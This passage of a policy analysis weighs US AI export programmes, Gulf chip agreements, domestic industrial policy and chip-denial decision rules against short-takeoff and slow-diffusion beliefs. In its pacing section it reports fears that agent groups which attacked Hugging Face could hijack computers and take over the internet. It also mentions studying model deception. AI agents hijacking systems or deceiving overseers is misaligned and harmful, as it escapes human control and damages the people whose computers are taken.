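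Commerce made a further concession to governments that want their own AI industry. In exceptional cases, a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" may supply the largest share of the hardware and infrastructure, or the models, in a package for its home country. A Brazilian cloud company could be the main infrastructure supplier in a package for Brazil, but not in one for Argentina.

Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported that this was three times what officials had expected, and that officials worried they had too few staff for their growing workload. Commerce had intended to decide within 60 days of a complete application. It named the first successful groups on 16 November, four and a half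 months after the deadline.

It chose 33 consortia, or 42 percent of the applications. Only 19 companies lead them, because several lead more than one, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). The leaders include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. By then Commerce was calling the scheme the American SI Exports Program.

American trade officials will present the chosen packages to foreign buyers as a "menu", and buyers may take single layers. The consortia get introductions to foreign governments, priority when they apply for export licences, and priority referrals to federal lenders. Trump's order lists loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and feasibility studies among the tools agencies can use. Commerce can still refuse a licence to a consortium it has chosen, and agencies can still refuse that consortium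 a loan or other support.

Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single foreign deal. They need to supply only the layers the customer wants, so a small company that makes, say, crop-monitoring software no longer has to find partners for the other four layers.

### The Gulf chip agreements

The largest chip exports have come from agreements with governments rather than from the menu. Washington had long blocked major sales to the Gulf states because it feared the chips would end up in China. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each. The UAE accepted American security terms, including the removal of Huawei equipment, according to the Fudan analysis. It also promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI over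 ten years. This promise is better evidence of goodwill than of how much the US will receive, because it amounts to $140 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the UAE's annual output.

In July 2026 the US gave the UAE much wider access to AI chips. G42 may buy the most advanced chips without limit but must become an American company within nine months, according to Mattone's (2026) *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* ("Trump releases chips for the Emirates despite the Chinese risk"). The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* describes the decision as recognition of the country's help in the war, so it seems to have had little to do with any theory of AI.

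Qatar's agreement followed on 23 November. In *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the U.S. Department of Commerce promised to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. American companies running data centres in Qatar can receive up to 200,000, and the state-owned company QAI up to 100,000. The terms cover physical security, remote access and checks on customers, and BIS will monitor compliance. Commerce didn't publish the detailed terms, so outsiders can't judge how hard they would be to evade. A week later, Nvidia said its partners planned to use more than 200,000 chips in Israel by 2030, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026).

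| Destination | Chips allowed or planned | Who would run them |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, 2025 | Up to 35,000 | Humain |
| UAE, 2025 | Up to 35,000 | G42 |
| UAE, July 2026 | No limit | G42, which must become American within nine months |
| Qatar, November 2026 | Up to 300,000 through 2028 | Two-thirds American companies, one-third QAI |
| Israel, November 2026 | More than 200,000 by 2030 | Nvidia's partners |

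All of these are upper limits or plans. Commerce has announced how many chips the Gulf companies may buy but has published no running total of deliveries, so the best public evidence of progress comes from construction. G42 is planning Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster inside a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported in December 2026 that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts a chip, 200 megawatts is enough for 100,000 to 130,000 chips, about three times G42's 2025 allowance. But a finished building may contain few working chips, and some of the space may be for American companies with their own licences.

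The Trump administration's terms for Qatar are closer to the Biden administration's than the two administrations' language suggests. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let an approved company from a middle-tier country own the equivalent of about 84,000 GB300s in its home country by 2027. If QAI buys GB300s, its limit is only a fifth higher, and it has an extra year to reach it. The larger change is that Trump negotiates with one government at a time, whereas Biden's rule would have let a company in any middle-tier country apply on published terms.

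### Deals that would have happened anyway

Winter-Levy and Tawil think the exports programme may mostly be credited with sales that American companies would have made anyway. They judge it by additionality, meaning whether federal support changes the outcome. The first project promoted under the programme was an AI data centre in South Korea, a close ally that already buys from American suppliers and was unlikely to choose a Chinese one.

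If officials count every sale by a chosen consortium, they could greatly overstate the effect of federal help. Suppose the consortia make 100 sales with help that costs an average of $2 million per sale, and 80 of those sales would have happened anyway. Taxpayers have then paid $200 million for 20 extra sales, or $10 million each. That could be a good price for a sale to a national health system in Indonesia but a poor one for a sale to another office in Seoul.

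The list of winners partly supports the criticism. Salesforce told Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, that its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. An established exporter may need little help to enter another country. But Salesforce may know exactly which government is hesitating and why, and an ambassador's support could be decisive there.

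Winter-Levy and Tawil blame the selection process. Commerce named no priority countries and explained its four selection criteria in fewer than 70 words. Companies were left to choose the markets and argue that their choices served the national interest. They will prefer customers who pay reliably, who are often in countries where the US already does well. Winter-Levy and Tawil want Commerce to publish a list of large, undecided countries and to ask applicants exactly what is blocking each deal.

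They acknowledge that this would be difficult. The deals that most need government help are also the most likely to fail commercially, and the governments most open to Chinese offers are also the most eager to balance Washington against Beijing. They also think an American government label could put some buyers off.

The case for the programme is strongest where companies can't remove an obstacle themselves. A foreign bank may want political assurances before it depends on American servers, and diplomats can help with those. A ministry may have a cheap Chinese loan that an American supplier can't match, and federal lenders can help with that. A ready-made package also helps a country with few engineers, which might otherwise choose Huawei because it offers everything in one contract. Single-deal applications are better than the menu for removing these obstacles, since officials can ask about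 a particular customer and obstacle.

For someone who expects slow diffusion, even a programme that wastes many subsidies could be worthwhile if a few sales shaped a country's hospitals or schools for decades. But those sales would have to lead to use, because a ministry that buys a complete system and leaves it idle adds to American exports without coming to depend on American technology.

### Chips abroad in a short takeoff

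The Gulf agreements look much riskier if AI may soon take over AI research. OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, and QAI may buy as many advanced chips. QAI would also need excellent researchers to build a comparable model, but someone with stolen weights could use the same chips to run large numbers of automated researchers. In a race where months matter, an American laboratory might also badly need those chips.

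The danger depends on who controls the chips. American cloud companies can remotely shut down their systems and delete the models on them, so a host government that seized a data center might get only the hardware. QAI's and Humain's chips would keep working if their governments broke with Washington, though new supplies would stop. Making G42 American would give US courts more power over the company, but its servers would still be in Abu Dhabi, where Emirati but not American police could enter the building.

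An enemy could also destroy the chips. The Abu Dhabi campus is within range of Iranian missiles, and at five gigawatts it would hold 2.5 to 3.3 million chips. In *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*, Combs (2026) reports that Ruth Berry of Nvidia said in October that the company's plans for the region hadn't changed. Nvidia gets paid when it sells the chips, so its confidence is weak evidence that they will be safe afterwards.

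A more ordinary risk is that G42 will rent computing power to rivals. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that the company's chief executive presented AI services as a possible export business for the UAE, and critics quoted by Mattone fear that Beijing will be among the customers. The November restrictions on remote access now limit this risk. They depend on the customer's nationality, so they should apply to G42 even after it becomes American. BIS would still have to find out who the customers really are, and the Megaspeed case showed how difficult that can be.

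Supporters reply that placing chips in the Gulf can increase the computing power under American control. Local opposition and slow grid connections delay data centres in the US, while the Gulf states have plenty of energy, land and money. Suppose American companies can obtain 100 units of chips in a year but have electricity at home for only 80. If the other 20 go to the Gulf, and American companies run two-thirds of them, as in Qatar, the computing power under American control rises from 80 units to about 93. If there is electricity at home for all 100, the same exports reduce it from 100 to about 93.

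The reply therefore depends on whether electricity is scarcer than chips. Microsoft has had chips it couldn't plug in, but CNAS reported in 2026 that chip production was limiting how fast companies could add computing power. The scarcer input may also change from year to year, which is a reason to authorise exports in stages rather than promise them through 2028.

Foreign money could add computing power inside the US too. The dollar-for-dollar investment reportedly required of the UAE and Saudi Arabia could pay for American data centres as large as the foreign ones. But a power station financed in 2026 may not run until 2029 or later, so the investment matters little to someone who expects the decisive period in 2027 or 2028. That person would also worry less about some of the foreign chips, since many of those planned for Qatar and Israel would arrive too late to matter.

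A strategist who expects a short takeoff worries much less about the export packages than about the chip agreements. A hospital in Kenya that accesses an American model over the internet uses some computing power but gets neither the model's weights nor the chips. The strategist could therefore support selling applications to almost everyone and still refuse QAI its 100,000 chips.

### Whether promotion and restriction conflict

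Commerce named the 33 consortia within a day of releasing the rule that restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. The International Trade Administration runs the exports programme, while the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. The close timing is therefore poor evidence of a shared plan.

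Still, the policies are compatible in principle. The rule limits who may use American chips, and the programme helps companies find acceptable users. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the US was "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology". It also exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. Chinese retailers can therefore keep renting American chips for that purpose, which preserves some revenue and does little to help them train frontier models.

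While chips are scarce, the restrictions may even help the programme, because chips that Chinese companies can no longer rent in Malaysia are available to other customers, including foreign governments that buy from the menu.

The rule's new licence requirement covers Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries. Winter-Levy and Tawil name Latin America and Southeast Asia as regions where China is trying to make its AI the standard choice. The US has therefore put new obstacles in front of some of the customers it most needs to win over. Priority licensing for the consortia could reduce the delay, but officials who are already short of staff would have to process the applications.

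The exemption for companies with American headquarters adds to the problem, because a Malaysian cloud company could be the national champion in an American export package and still need a licence that Microsoft wouldn't. This makes sense to someone worried about smuggling or a short takeoff, because an American operator is easier to supervise. But a Malaysian minister who wants a domestic AI industry may see it as a reason to consider buying from Huawei.

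## Domestic industrial policy under each belief

The US government is a small investor in AI compared with large technology companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings. Federal money therefore makes the most difference for things that companies can't buy, or won't pay for because others would get much of the benefit.

Someone who expects a short and decisive takeoff would start with very large training sites and fast power connections for them. They would also want the government to help secure the laboratories, and might want it to run a national project. Someone who expects slow diffusion would start with worker training, advice for small firms and better use of AI in public agencies, then support robotics, manufacturing and open models that any company can adapt. Companies underinvest in some of these. For example,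 a firm that trains its staff to use AI may lose them to a competitor.

### The Manhattan Project proposal

In November 2024 the leading recommendation of the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) was that Congress fund a national AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The commission defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, a higher standard than most definitions.

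The commission proposed multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement. Manufacturers must fill DX-rated orders before all others, so the project would get transformers before a hospital that also needed them.

This priority might have mattered more than the money. The original Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of national output in its most expensive year. The same share today would be roughly $125 billion, less than a fifth of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. A national project could pool chips that now belong to competing companies, which would be hard to achieve with money alone. But pooling would take chips away from paying customers, whose fees help fund the next generation of models. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang objected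 in *Superintelligence Strategy* that China would notice such a project and might sabotage it.

It would also be hard to tell when the project had succeeded, because experts still disagree about what counts as AGI. The physicists of the 1940s could test a bomb. An essay on Vandenbroeck's website warns against distorting policy by "dashing for something that might not exist". Progress in 2026 has made that warning less persuasive, but officials would still have to choose a definition of AGI before they could set the project a goal.

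Congress has not created the programme. The closest equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and which is listed among the executive orders on the official page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. Trump compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to help scientists use AI on problems such as fusion power and new materials. To do this, the Energy Department is connecting the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and robotic equipment. In December 2025, 24 organisations agreed to take part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. These companies still compete and keep their own chips, so the mission does more to spread AI through science than to concentrate resources on AGI.

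### Laboratory security

Someone who expects a decisive advantage would put security before almost everything else, because a lead is worth much less if a rival can copy it. Companies have too little reason to pay for this security themselves, because they bear the whole cost while a theft would harm the entire country.

A well-protected laboratory keeps its model weights on a few machines, lets very few employees access them, limits how fast data can leave, and watches for spies among its staff. The government can help by sharing intelligence about planned attacks, running background checks, and using its own hackers to test the defences.

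These precautions slow research. Suppose they set a laboratory back by 10 percent of a year's progress, or 1.2 months, and a theft would wipe out a nine-month lead. The precautions are then worthwhile if they reduce the chance of a theft that year by more than about 13 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 9). If AI spreads slowly, a thief still has to train workers and reorganise companies, so the theft does less damage. Security is still useful in that case, because banks and hospitals won't give their records to a service they don't trust.

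### A national diffusion strategy

In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Jeffrey Ding calls for a US national strategy for a "diffusion marathon". He thinks the country is wrongly preparing for a sprint to AGI, which national security officials imagine will end within a few years. In the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), he explains that this means looking beyond the leading laboratories and universities and asking whether their inventions reach small businesses in Iowa or the inland Chinese province of Qinghai.

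Ding has recommended practical measures since 2023, some of them in an essay summarised in Knowt's *The Innovation Fallacy*, a set of study notes, and others in CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*:

- Train many more AI engineers, at more colleges, with more support for community colleges and the workforce programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.
- Invest in applied technology centres, where companies can test new methods.
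- Expand field services such as the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a federally supported network that advises manufacturers.
- Help small and medium-sized firms develop their own AI capabilities, partly through public-private partnerships.
- Put more effort into "running fast" than into restricting China's access to technology.

His evidence is mostly historical. He points out that the Soviet Union was a leading innovator in electricity, but that by 1970 the US had spread it more widely. In 1907, as machine tools were spreading, American factories had more than twice as much machine horsepower per worker as British or German ones. The horsepower figure is good evidence that American industry used more machinery, but not of how much of the difference came from training. The Soviet comparison is weaker, because central planning held back the Soviet economy in many other ways.

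The evidence for field services is more direct. The economist Ron Jarmin studied American factories between 1987 and 1992 and found that those that used manufacturing extension services had 3.4 to 16 percent more productivity growth than similar factories that didn't. Jarmin tried to correct for the possibility that well-run factories are more likely to ask for help, but the true effect could still be smaller. The services dealt with older technology, but a small manufacturer choosing an AI inspection system has a similar problem, since it may not have an engineer who can tell whether the product will work on its parts.

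The US already has many of the institutions that such a strategy would use. Participants at the workshop covered in NSF's *AI Ready America Workshop Report* listed agricultural extension offices, small-business centres, libraries and community colleges, but said these institutions lacked the staff, training and steady funding to teach people about AI. They thought the best investment would be in the advisers who work there rather than in the end users. The Mercatus Center says that training people to integrate AI into a business requires different policies from training PhD researchers.

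Such advice would be cheap compared with a data centre. Suppose an adviser costs $150,000 a year and can help 30 firms a year. Reaching a million firms over five years, about a sixth of all American firms with employees, would take roughly 6,700 advisers and cost $1 billion a year. That is less than 0.2 percent of the four companies' planned spending. Finding 6,700 people who understand both AI and small businesses would probably be harder than finding the money. If AI agents become good enough to give this advice, the government may need far fewer advisers, and a training programme that takes five years to build could be ready too late to be useful.

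Ding told senators in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023) that China is far from being a scientific and technological superpower when judged by its capacity for diffusion. The US may still need to act urgently even if it already has the advantage Ding considers most important, because training institutions take years to build and can decline, and his figures predate much of China's recent progress in AI.

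### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio wrote it, according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*. They organised it around innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, and didn't mention AGI. On its official page, the administration gives this reason for racing: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards". That reason is closer to the slow-diffusion view than to a belief in decisive advantage.

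The table sorts the plan's main domestic measures by the belief they serve best, with examples of what the government has done since.

| Measure in the plan | Belief it mainly serves | Examples of action since |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits and federal land for data centres | Both | Trump ordered faster permits; the Energy Department offered four of its sites |
| More electricity and a stronger grid | Both | The energy secretary asked federal regulators to standardise grid connections for users above 20 megawatts |
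| More American chip manufacturing | Both | Federal stakes in Intel and other companies |
| Tests of advanced models for security risks | Short takeoff | CAISI tested American and Chinese models |
| AI in federal agencies | Slow diffusion | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered agencies their chatbots for $1 or less for a year |
| Training and AI literacy | Slow diffusion | The Labor Department told states they could use existing training funds for AI |
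| Open models | Slow diffusion | The National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia committed $152 million to open models for science |

The plan also calls for supporting robotics and drone manufacturing through existing research programmes and talks with industry about supply chains. That is a modest response to China's lead in robots, though a large subsidy might only have helped companies buy machines they couldn't yet use well.

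On laboratory security, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio told agencies to work with AI developers against hackers and disloyal employees. They also wanted new standards for high-security data centres that serve the armed forces and intelligence agencies. But they didn't set a standard that private laboratories would have to meet. These measures offer very little protection if one of those laboratories may soon build a system that gives a decisive advantage.

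Trump signed another order on advanced AI and security in June 2026. Lawfare reports that it called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. Early access could help officials prepare for new hacking tools, but it would be less useful in a short takeoff, when a company might use its best model internally for months before planning to release it.

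Only Congress can provide a large new budget. In January 2026 the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) listed a hearing with Kratsios to prepare for possible legislation. Most of the examples in the table come from presidential orders, existing funds or deals with companies, which are quick to arrange but can end quickly. A chatbot that costs an agency $1 this year may cost much more when the offer ends, and staff may not change how they work once they have it.

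Ding credits the administration with recognising that slow adoption is the main bottleneck, but he told the South China Morning Post that its other policies had done far more damage to diffusion. He compared its measures to treating a sprained ankle while the patient bleeds to death. The administration's 2026 budget proposal supports part of this criticism, since it would have ended federal funding for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership and cut the NSF's budget by more than half. Congress rejected most of the NSF cut, however, so the proposal is better evidence of the administration's priorities than of the harm done.

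### National champions and federal shareholdings

On 15 November 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration planned to name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The aim was to help them win foreign customers from Chinese companies by bundling chips, models and other products, according to *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* (Stan, 2026).

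The next day, the Commerce Department named its 33 export consortia, which offer the same kind of bundle. The newspaper may have been describing that announcement. But Stan still wrote on 19 November that the companies were reportedly about to become champions, so the administration may have planned a separate list.

Either way, the plan has little in common with a national AGI project. Governments that promote national champions usually concentrate money or protection on one or two companies, as European governments did with Airbus. Naming more than two dozen companies, many of them direct competitors, doesn't pool their chips or researchers. The plan suits a strategist who wants larger foreign markets. At home, the main risk is that officials will favour well-known companies over smaller ones that are better at helping hospitals or factories use AI.

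The administration has gone further in chip manufacturing by becoming a shareholder. In August 2025 Trump announced that the government would take 10 percent of Intel in exchange for roughly $11 billion in subsidies. Nazzaro (2026), in *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*, reports that the Commerce Department later signed letters of intent to give seven companies a combined $874 million for minority stakes. GlobalFoundries could receive up to $300 million, Kepler $245 million and Multibeam $140 million. Senator Todd Young, who drafted the foundation of the CHIPS and Science Act, said of the Intel deal that the law was never meant to make the government a major shareholder.

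Shares in subsidized companies may give taxpayers a return, but they don't increase the subsidy or speed up construction. The usefulness of a subsidy also depends on what the company makes. GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced processors in 2018 and now produces many chips for cars, phones and industrial equipment. Subsidizing it therefore helps manufacturing and robotics more than it helps replace the Taiwanese factories that make Nvidia's best chips.

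### Electricity and chip factories

*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) recommends starting with "no-regret steps". Electricity supply and chip manufacturing are obvious candidates because both camps want more of them. The camps disagree about where to build this capacity and how soon it must be ready.

A training site with three million chips would need about as much power as four to six large nuclear reactors produce. Someone who expects the decisive period in 2027 or 2028 would want the power at a few sites immediately, perhaps from gas turbines next to the data centres. New reactors would come too late, and so would long transmission lines, which often take about ten years. But lines and reactors are good investments for someone who expects AI to spread over decades, because they can also supply factories and keep electricity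 prices down for everyone else.

Chip factories also take years to build, so a subsidy granted today can do little to help if takeoff comes in 2027. It would help in a longer competition, especially if war or a blockade cut off supplies from Taiwan. A strategist who expects an early takeoff might therefore support the subsidy as insurance against being wrong about the date, but would want to spend first on power connections and security.

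Adoption also helps pay for frontier AI development. CSIS's *It’s Time for AI Policy to Get Serious About the AI Adoption* argues that large investments in AI supply will succeed only if the rest of the economy creates enough demand quickly enough. If businesses don't buy AI services, investors may stop funding larger training sites. Helping a small manufacturer use AI can therefore make sense under either belief, provided there are enough chips to serve it.

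### Where the priorities conflict

Training takes chips away from everyday use. The chips OpenAI used to train Astra could have served hundreds of millions of people a month instead. If a government gave training sites priority for scarce chips, AI services would become more expensive or slower for everyone else, as they would have under the USCC's DX rating.

Electricity creates a similar choice. If a region can supply only one more gigawatt in the next three years, it could connect either one very large training site or 20 factories that need 50 megawatts each. The training site would probably pay more for fast access. If AI spreads slowly, though, the factories might do more for American manufacturing, and their owners can't easily move to wherever the next power station opens.

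Openness and security also conflict. The Action Plan supports open models because small companies can adapt them cheaply and keep their data on their own machines. But once a company publishes a model's weights, foreign laboratories can use them without having to steal them. Delaying publication could reduce this conflict. If the best Chinese models are nine months behind the American frontier, Chinese developers would learn little from an American model that is a year behind it, though they might pick up some useful methods. The delay would have to grow with the American lead, so in a short takeoff American businesses would get open models that were increasingly far behind the best ones.

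The conflict over chips should ease with time, because a cluster built for training can serve customers once newer chips replace it at the frontier. But for a strategist who expects the next two years to be decisive, that would come too late, because the government would have to choose between training and serving customers during those years.

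## Choosing a policy without knowing which belief is right

Officials have to act before they know whether takeoff will be short. They must rule on chip licences now, and a power station ordered today may not start running until the 2030s. A simple rule shows how likely a decisive takeoff has to be before blocking American chip sales to China makes sense.

Let p be the chance that AI soon gives its first owner a decisive advantage. Let B be the benefit of denial to the US in that case, and C its cost if AI spreads slowly instead. Denial is the better choice if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

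pB > (1 − p)C

which is the same as

p > C/(B + C)

If B is ten times C, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 percent. A person can doubt much of the dominance argument and still be above the threshold. For example, giving each of its four beliefs a 55 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, puts the whole argument at about 9 percent. If B equalled C, the threshold would be 50 percent, and each belief would need a chance of about 84 percent to reach it.

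Two officials can also agree about AI and still disagree about denying chips. Suppose both put p at 15 percent. The official who thinks B is ten times C should support denial. The one who thinks B is three times C has a threshold of 25 percent, and so should oppose it.

### Problems with the rule

B may be negative. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the US obtained the overwhelming advantage that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants it to have. China might attack Taiwan, or cut corners on safety to catch up. Suppose a Chinese victory would do 100 units of harm, and a war or a loss of control would do 200. If denial cuts the chance of a Chinese victory by ten percentage points but raises the chance of war or loss of control by three, B is 10 − 6 = 4. If it raises that chance by six points, B is −2. Denial then does harm even if takeoff is certain, so no value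 of p can justify it as long as C is positive.

C is also uncertain, and it may be small at the moment. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell other buyers the chips it can't sell to China, and on Rhodium's figures denial wouldn't leave China with more computing power by 2030 than sales would. The remaining drawbacks are mainly lost influence over Chinese companies and the risk that Beijing retaliates, for example by withholding rare earths. Someone who considers these minor could support denial even if p were only 2 or 3 percent.

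But C may grow as Chinese companies move to Huawei's chips and software. If it starts at a tenth of B and grows by half each year, the threshold rises from 9 percent to 18 percent after two years and 34 percent after four. B would probably shrink meanwhile, because export controls withhold less from a country that makes its own chips. So controls that are justified in 2026 could be a mistake by 2030. Lifting them then wouldn't bring back customers who had already switched, so officials should count that future loss when deciding whether to impose controls.

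Very large stakes cause a different problem. If someone considers permanent Chinese dominance 10,000 times as bad as C, the threshold falls to about 0.01 percent, and hardly any evidence could bring p below it. The same reasoning works equally well against chip controls, since a tiny chance that they lead to nuclear war would be enough to rule them out.

It helps to measure both disasters on the same scale and compare how much the policy changes the probability of each. If a Chinese victory and a nuclear war are equally bad, only the probabilities matter. In the takeoff case, denial is then justified only if it lowers the probability of a Chinese victory by more than it raises the probability of a nuclear war. Those changes are hard to estimate, but evidence about chips, theft and Chinese intentions can help.

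### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

The rule allows for only two futures, although B depends heavily on whether China can copy what American companies build. Jake Sullivan offers a more detailed framework with Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the US government. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which Foreign Affairs published on 27 January, sort possible futures by three questions:

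- Will AI reach superintelligence, or will it remain "bounded and jagged", meaning very good at some tasks, poor at others, and limited for a long time?
- Will it be easy or hard to catch up with a breakthrough?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or planning to copy and spread what others invent?

Two answers to each question give eight worlds.

| AI progress | Catching up | China | What they recommend |
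|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project; enforce chip controls as far as possible; discuss limits with China |
| Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead without a crash programme; slow down for safety if necessary |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Stay at the frontier, but concentrate on defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons |
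| Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences; invest in robotics and exports |
| Bounded | Hard | Racing | Fund long-term research and manufacturing; push adoption at home and abroad |
| Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead for medicine, education and safe exports |
| Bounded | Easy | Racing | Finance AI projects abroad; publish or widely license safe models |
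| Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Let expected sales guide investment; make American and allied systems the default |

Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the world they think most likely, test each major policy against it, and then protect the country against the worst outcomes in the other worlds, even unlikely ones. This means asking which policies work in several worlds, which ones the government could reverse, and which would do damage if the main forecast were wrong. Sullivan and Feldman want a plan ready for each of the eight worlds, and they want the National Security Council to test policies against all of them. Computing power, energy, research, skilled people, manufacturing, risk management and allies are useful in most of the worlds.

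It is useful to ask whether rivals could catch up, because people who debate AGI often assume that whoever builds it first will keep it to themselves. If copying is easy, even superintelligence might not give the US a lasting advantage, and the government might do more good by spending money on defences than on reaching it first.

However, the framework doesn't include dates, so it puts superintelligence in 2028 and superintelligence in 2045 in the same world, although an H200 sold to China today would matter only in the earlier case. Sullivan and Feldman also say that with superintelligence "even a narrow lead could prove decisive", which assumes much of what James Fearon disputes about factories, armies and nuclear weapons.

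The three answers also affect one another. Someone who gave superintelligence a 40 percent chance, and even odds on the other two questions, might put the chance of the arms race in the top row at 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 percent. But Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" if the US reached superintelligence, which would make the chance higher. A policy may also help create the conditions that justify it, as export controls can by making it harder to catch up.

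The framework doesn't supply probabilities, so two officials could apply it faithfully and still disagree about H200s. They would at least know which of the three questions they disagreed on.

### Policies that hedge and policies that bet

Stopping chip smuggling helps in most cases. Rhodium Group considers it necessary for a coherent policy whether Washington wants to sell computing power to China or withhold it. Smuggled chips undermine efforts to withhold computing power, and they give the US little influence because a smuggler's customers never agree to American terms. One example of enforcement is the Commerce Department's blacklisting of Megaspeed and six other companies in November 2026. Investigations cost money and can annoy the governments of countries the chips pass through, but these drawbacks are small compared with the value of knowing who has the chips.

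Licensing access to rented chips lets officials change their decision later. Under the November rule, they can let a Chinese company use an American-run data centre abroad this year and refuse next year. But the company would keep any model it had already trained.

Governments can also prepare for a slowdown before deciding whether they want one. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a July letter in which employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked for tools to slow AI development if necessary. Such tools could include ways to check what a large data centre is doing. They take time to develop, so a government that waits until it is sure it needs them will probably be too late.

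Selling H200s to China outright is a bet on slow diffusion. If takeoff comes in 2028, China could use the chips it already has to run automated researchers at the wrong moment for the US. The congressional commission's proposed Manhattan Project is the opposite bet. It would take chips and electrical equipment from ordinary users to speed up a breakthrough that might not come.

Similar warnings about betting on frontier AI date back to at least 2024, when CNAS's *Trump Must Rebalance America's AI Strategy* compared President Biden's reliance on forecasts about large models to a central bank basing its policy on cryptocurrency hype. AI has since advanced so quickly that the comparison looks too dismissive. But the general warning also applies to officials who now base their whole policy on an expectation of slow progress.

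| Policy | If takeoff is short and decisive | If AI spreads slowly | Can the US reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklisting smugglers | China gets fewer chips | Buyers have more reason to accept American terms | Yes |
| Licensing rented chips case by case | The US can cut off access | American companies earn money and influence | Mostly |
| Selling H200s | China can run more automated researchers | Chinese companies may stay dependent | Not for delivered chips |
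| A national AGI project | The US can pool its chips | Ordinary users get fewer chips | Only with delays and waste |

### Pacing

Slowing down AI development is the hardest choice because, if takeoff is short, it reduces the danger of losing control of AI but increases the danger of losing the lead. Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He said AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers.

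Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He didn't see the point of slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cheating. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so he believes they would now use the time well.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined legislation but rejected stopping or pausing AI altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable". The legislation would require companies to assess risks, accept outside tests, and give evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that companies would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block dangerous training runs.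 Parekh reports that Amodei would rather tie these limits to what a model can do than to the computing power behind it, because companies could then move faster by making their models safer.

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic has introduced its own, shorter wait of 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, and the delay could grow.

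Rhodium's Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds take the hawks' argument to mean that the US can safely slow down only if China slows down too, which makes tight controls essential. Amodei's position seems less absolute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises him as saying that the US has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills on chips and chipmaking to protect that advantage. But Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that he would back a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

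Whether the US can slow down alone depends on how long the delay is compared with its lead. If American companies were 18 months from a dangerous level of capability and China were nine months behind them, China would reach that level in month 27 at a steady pace.

| Extra time the US takes | US arrives | China arrives at its present pace | Cut in China's pace needed to keep a nine-month lead |
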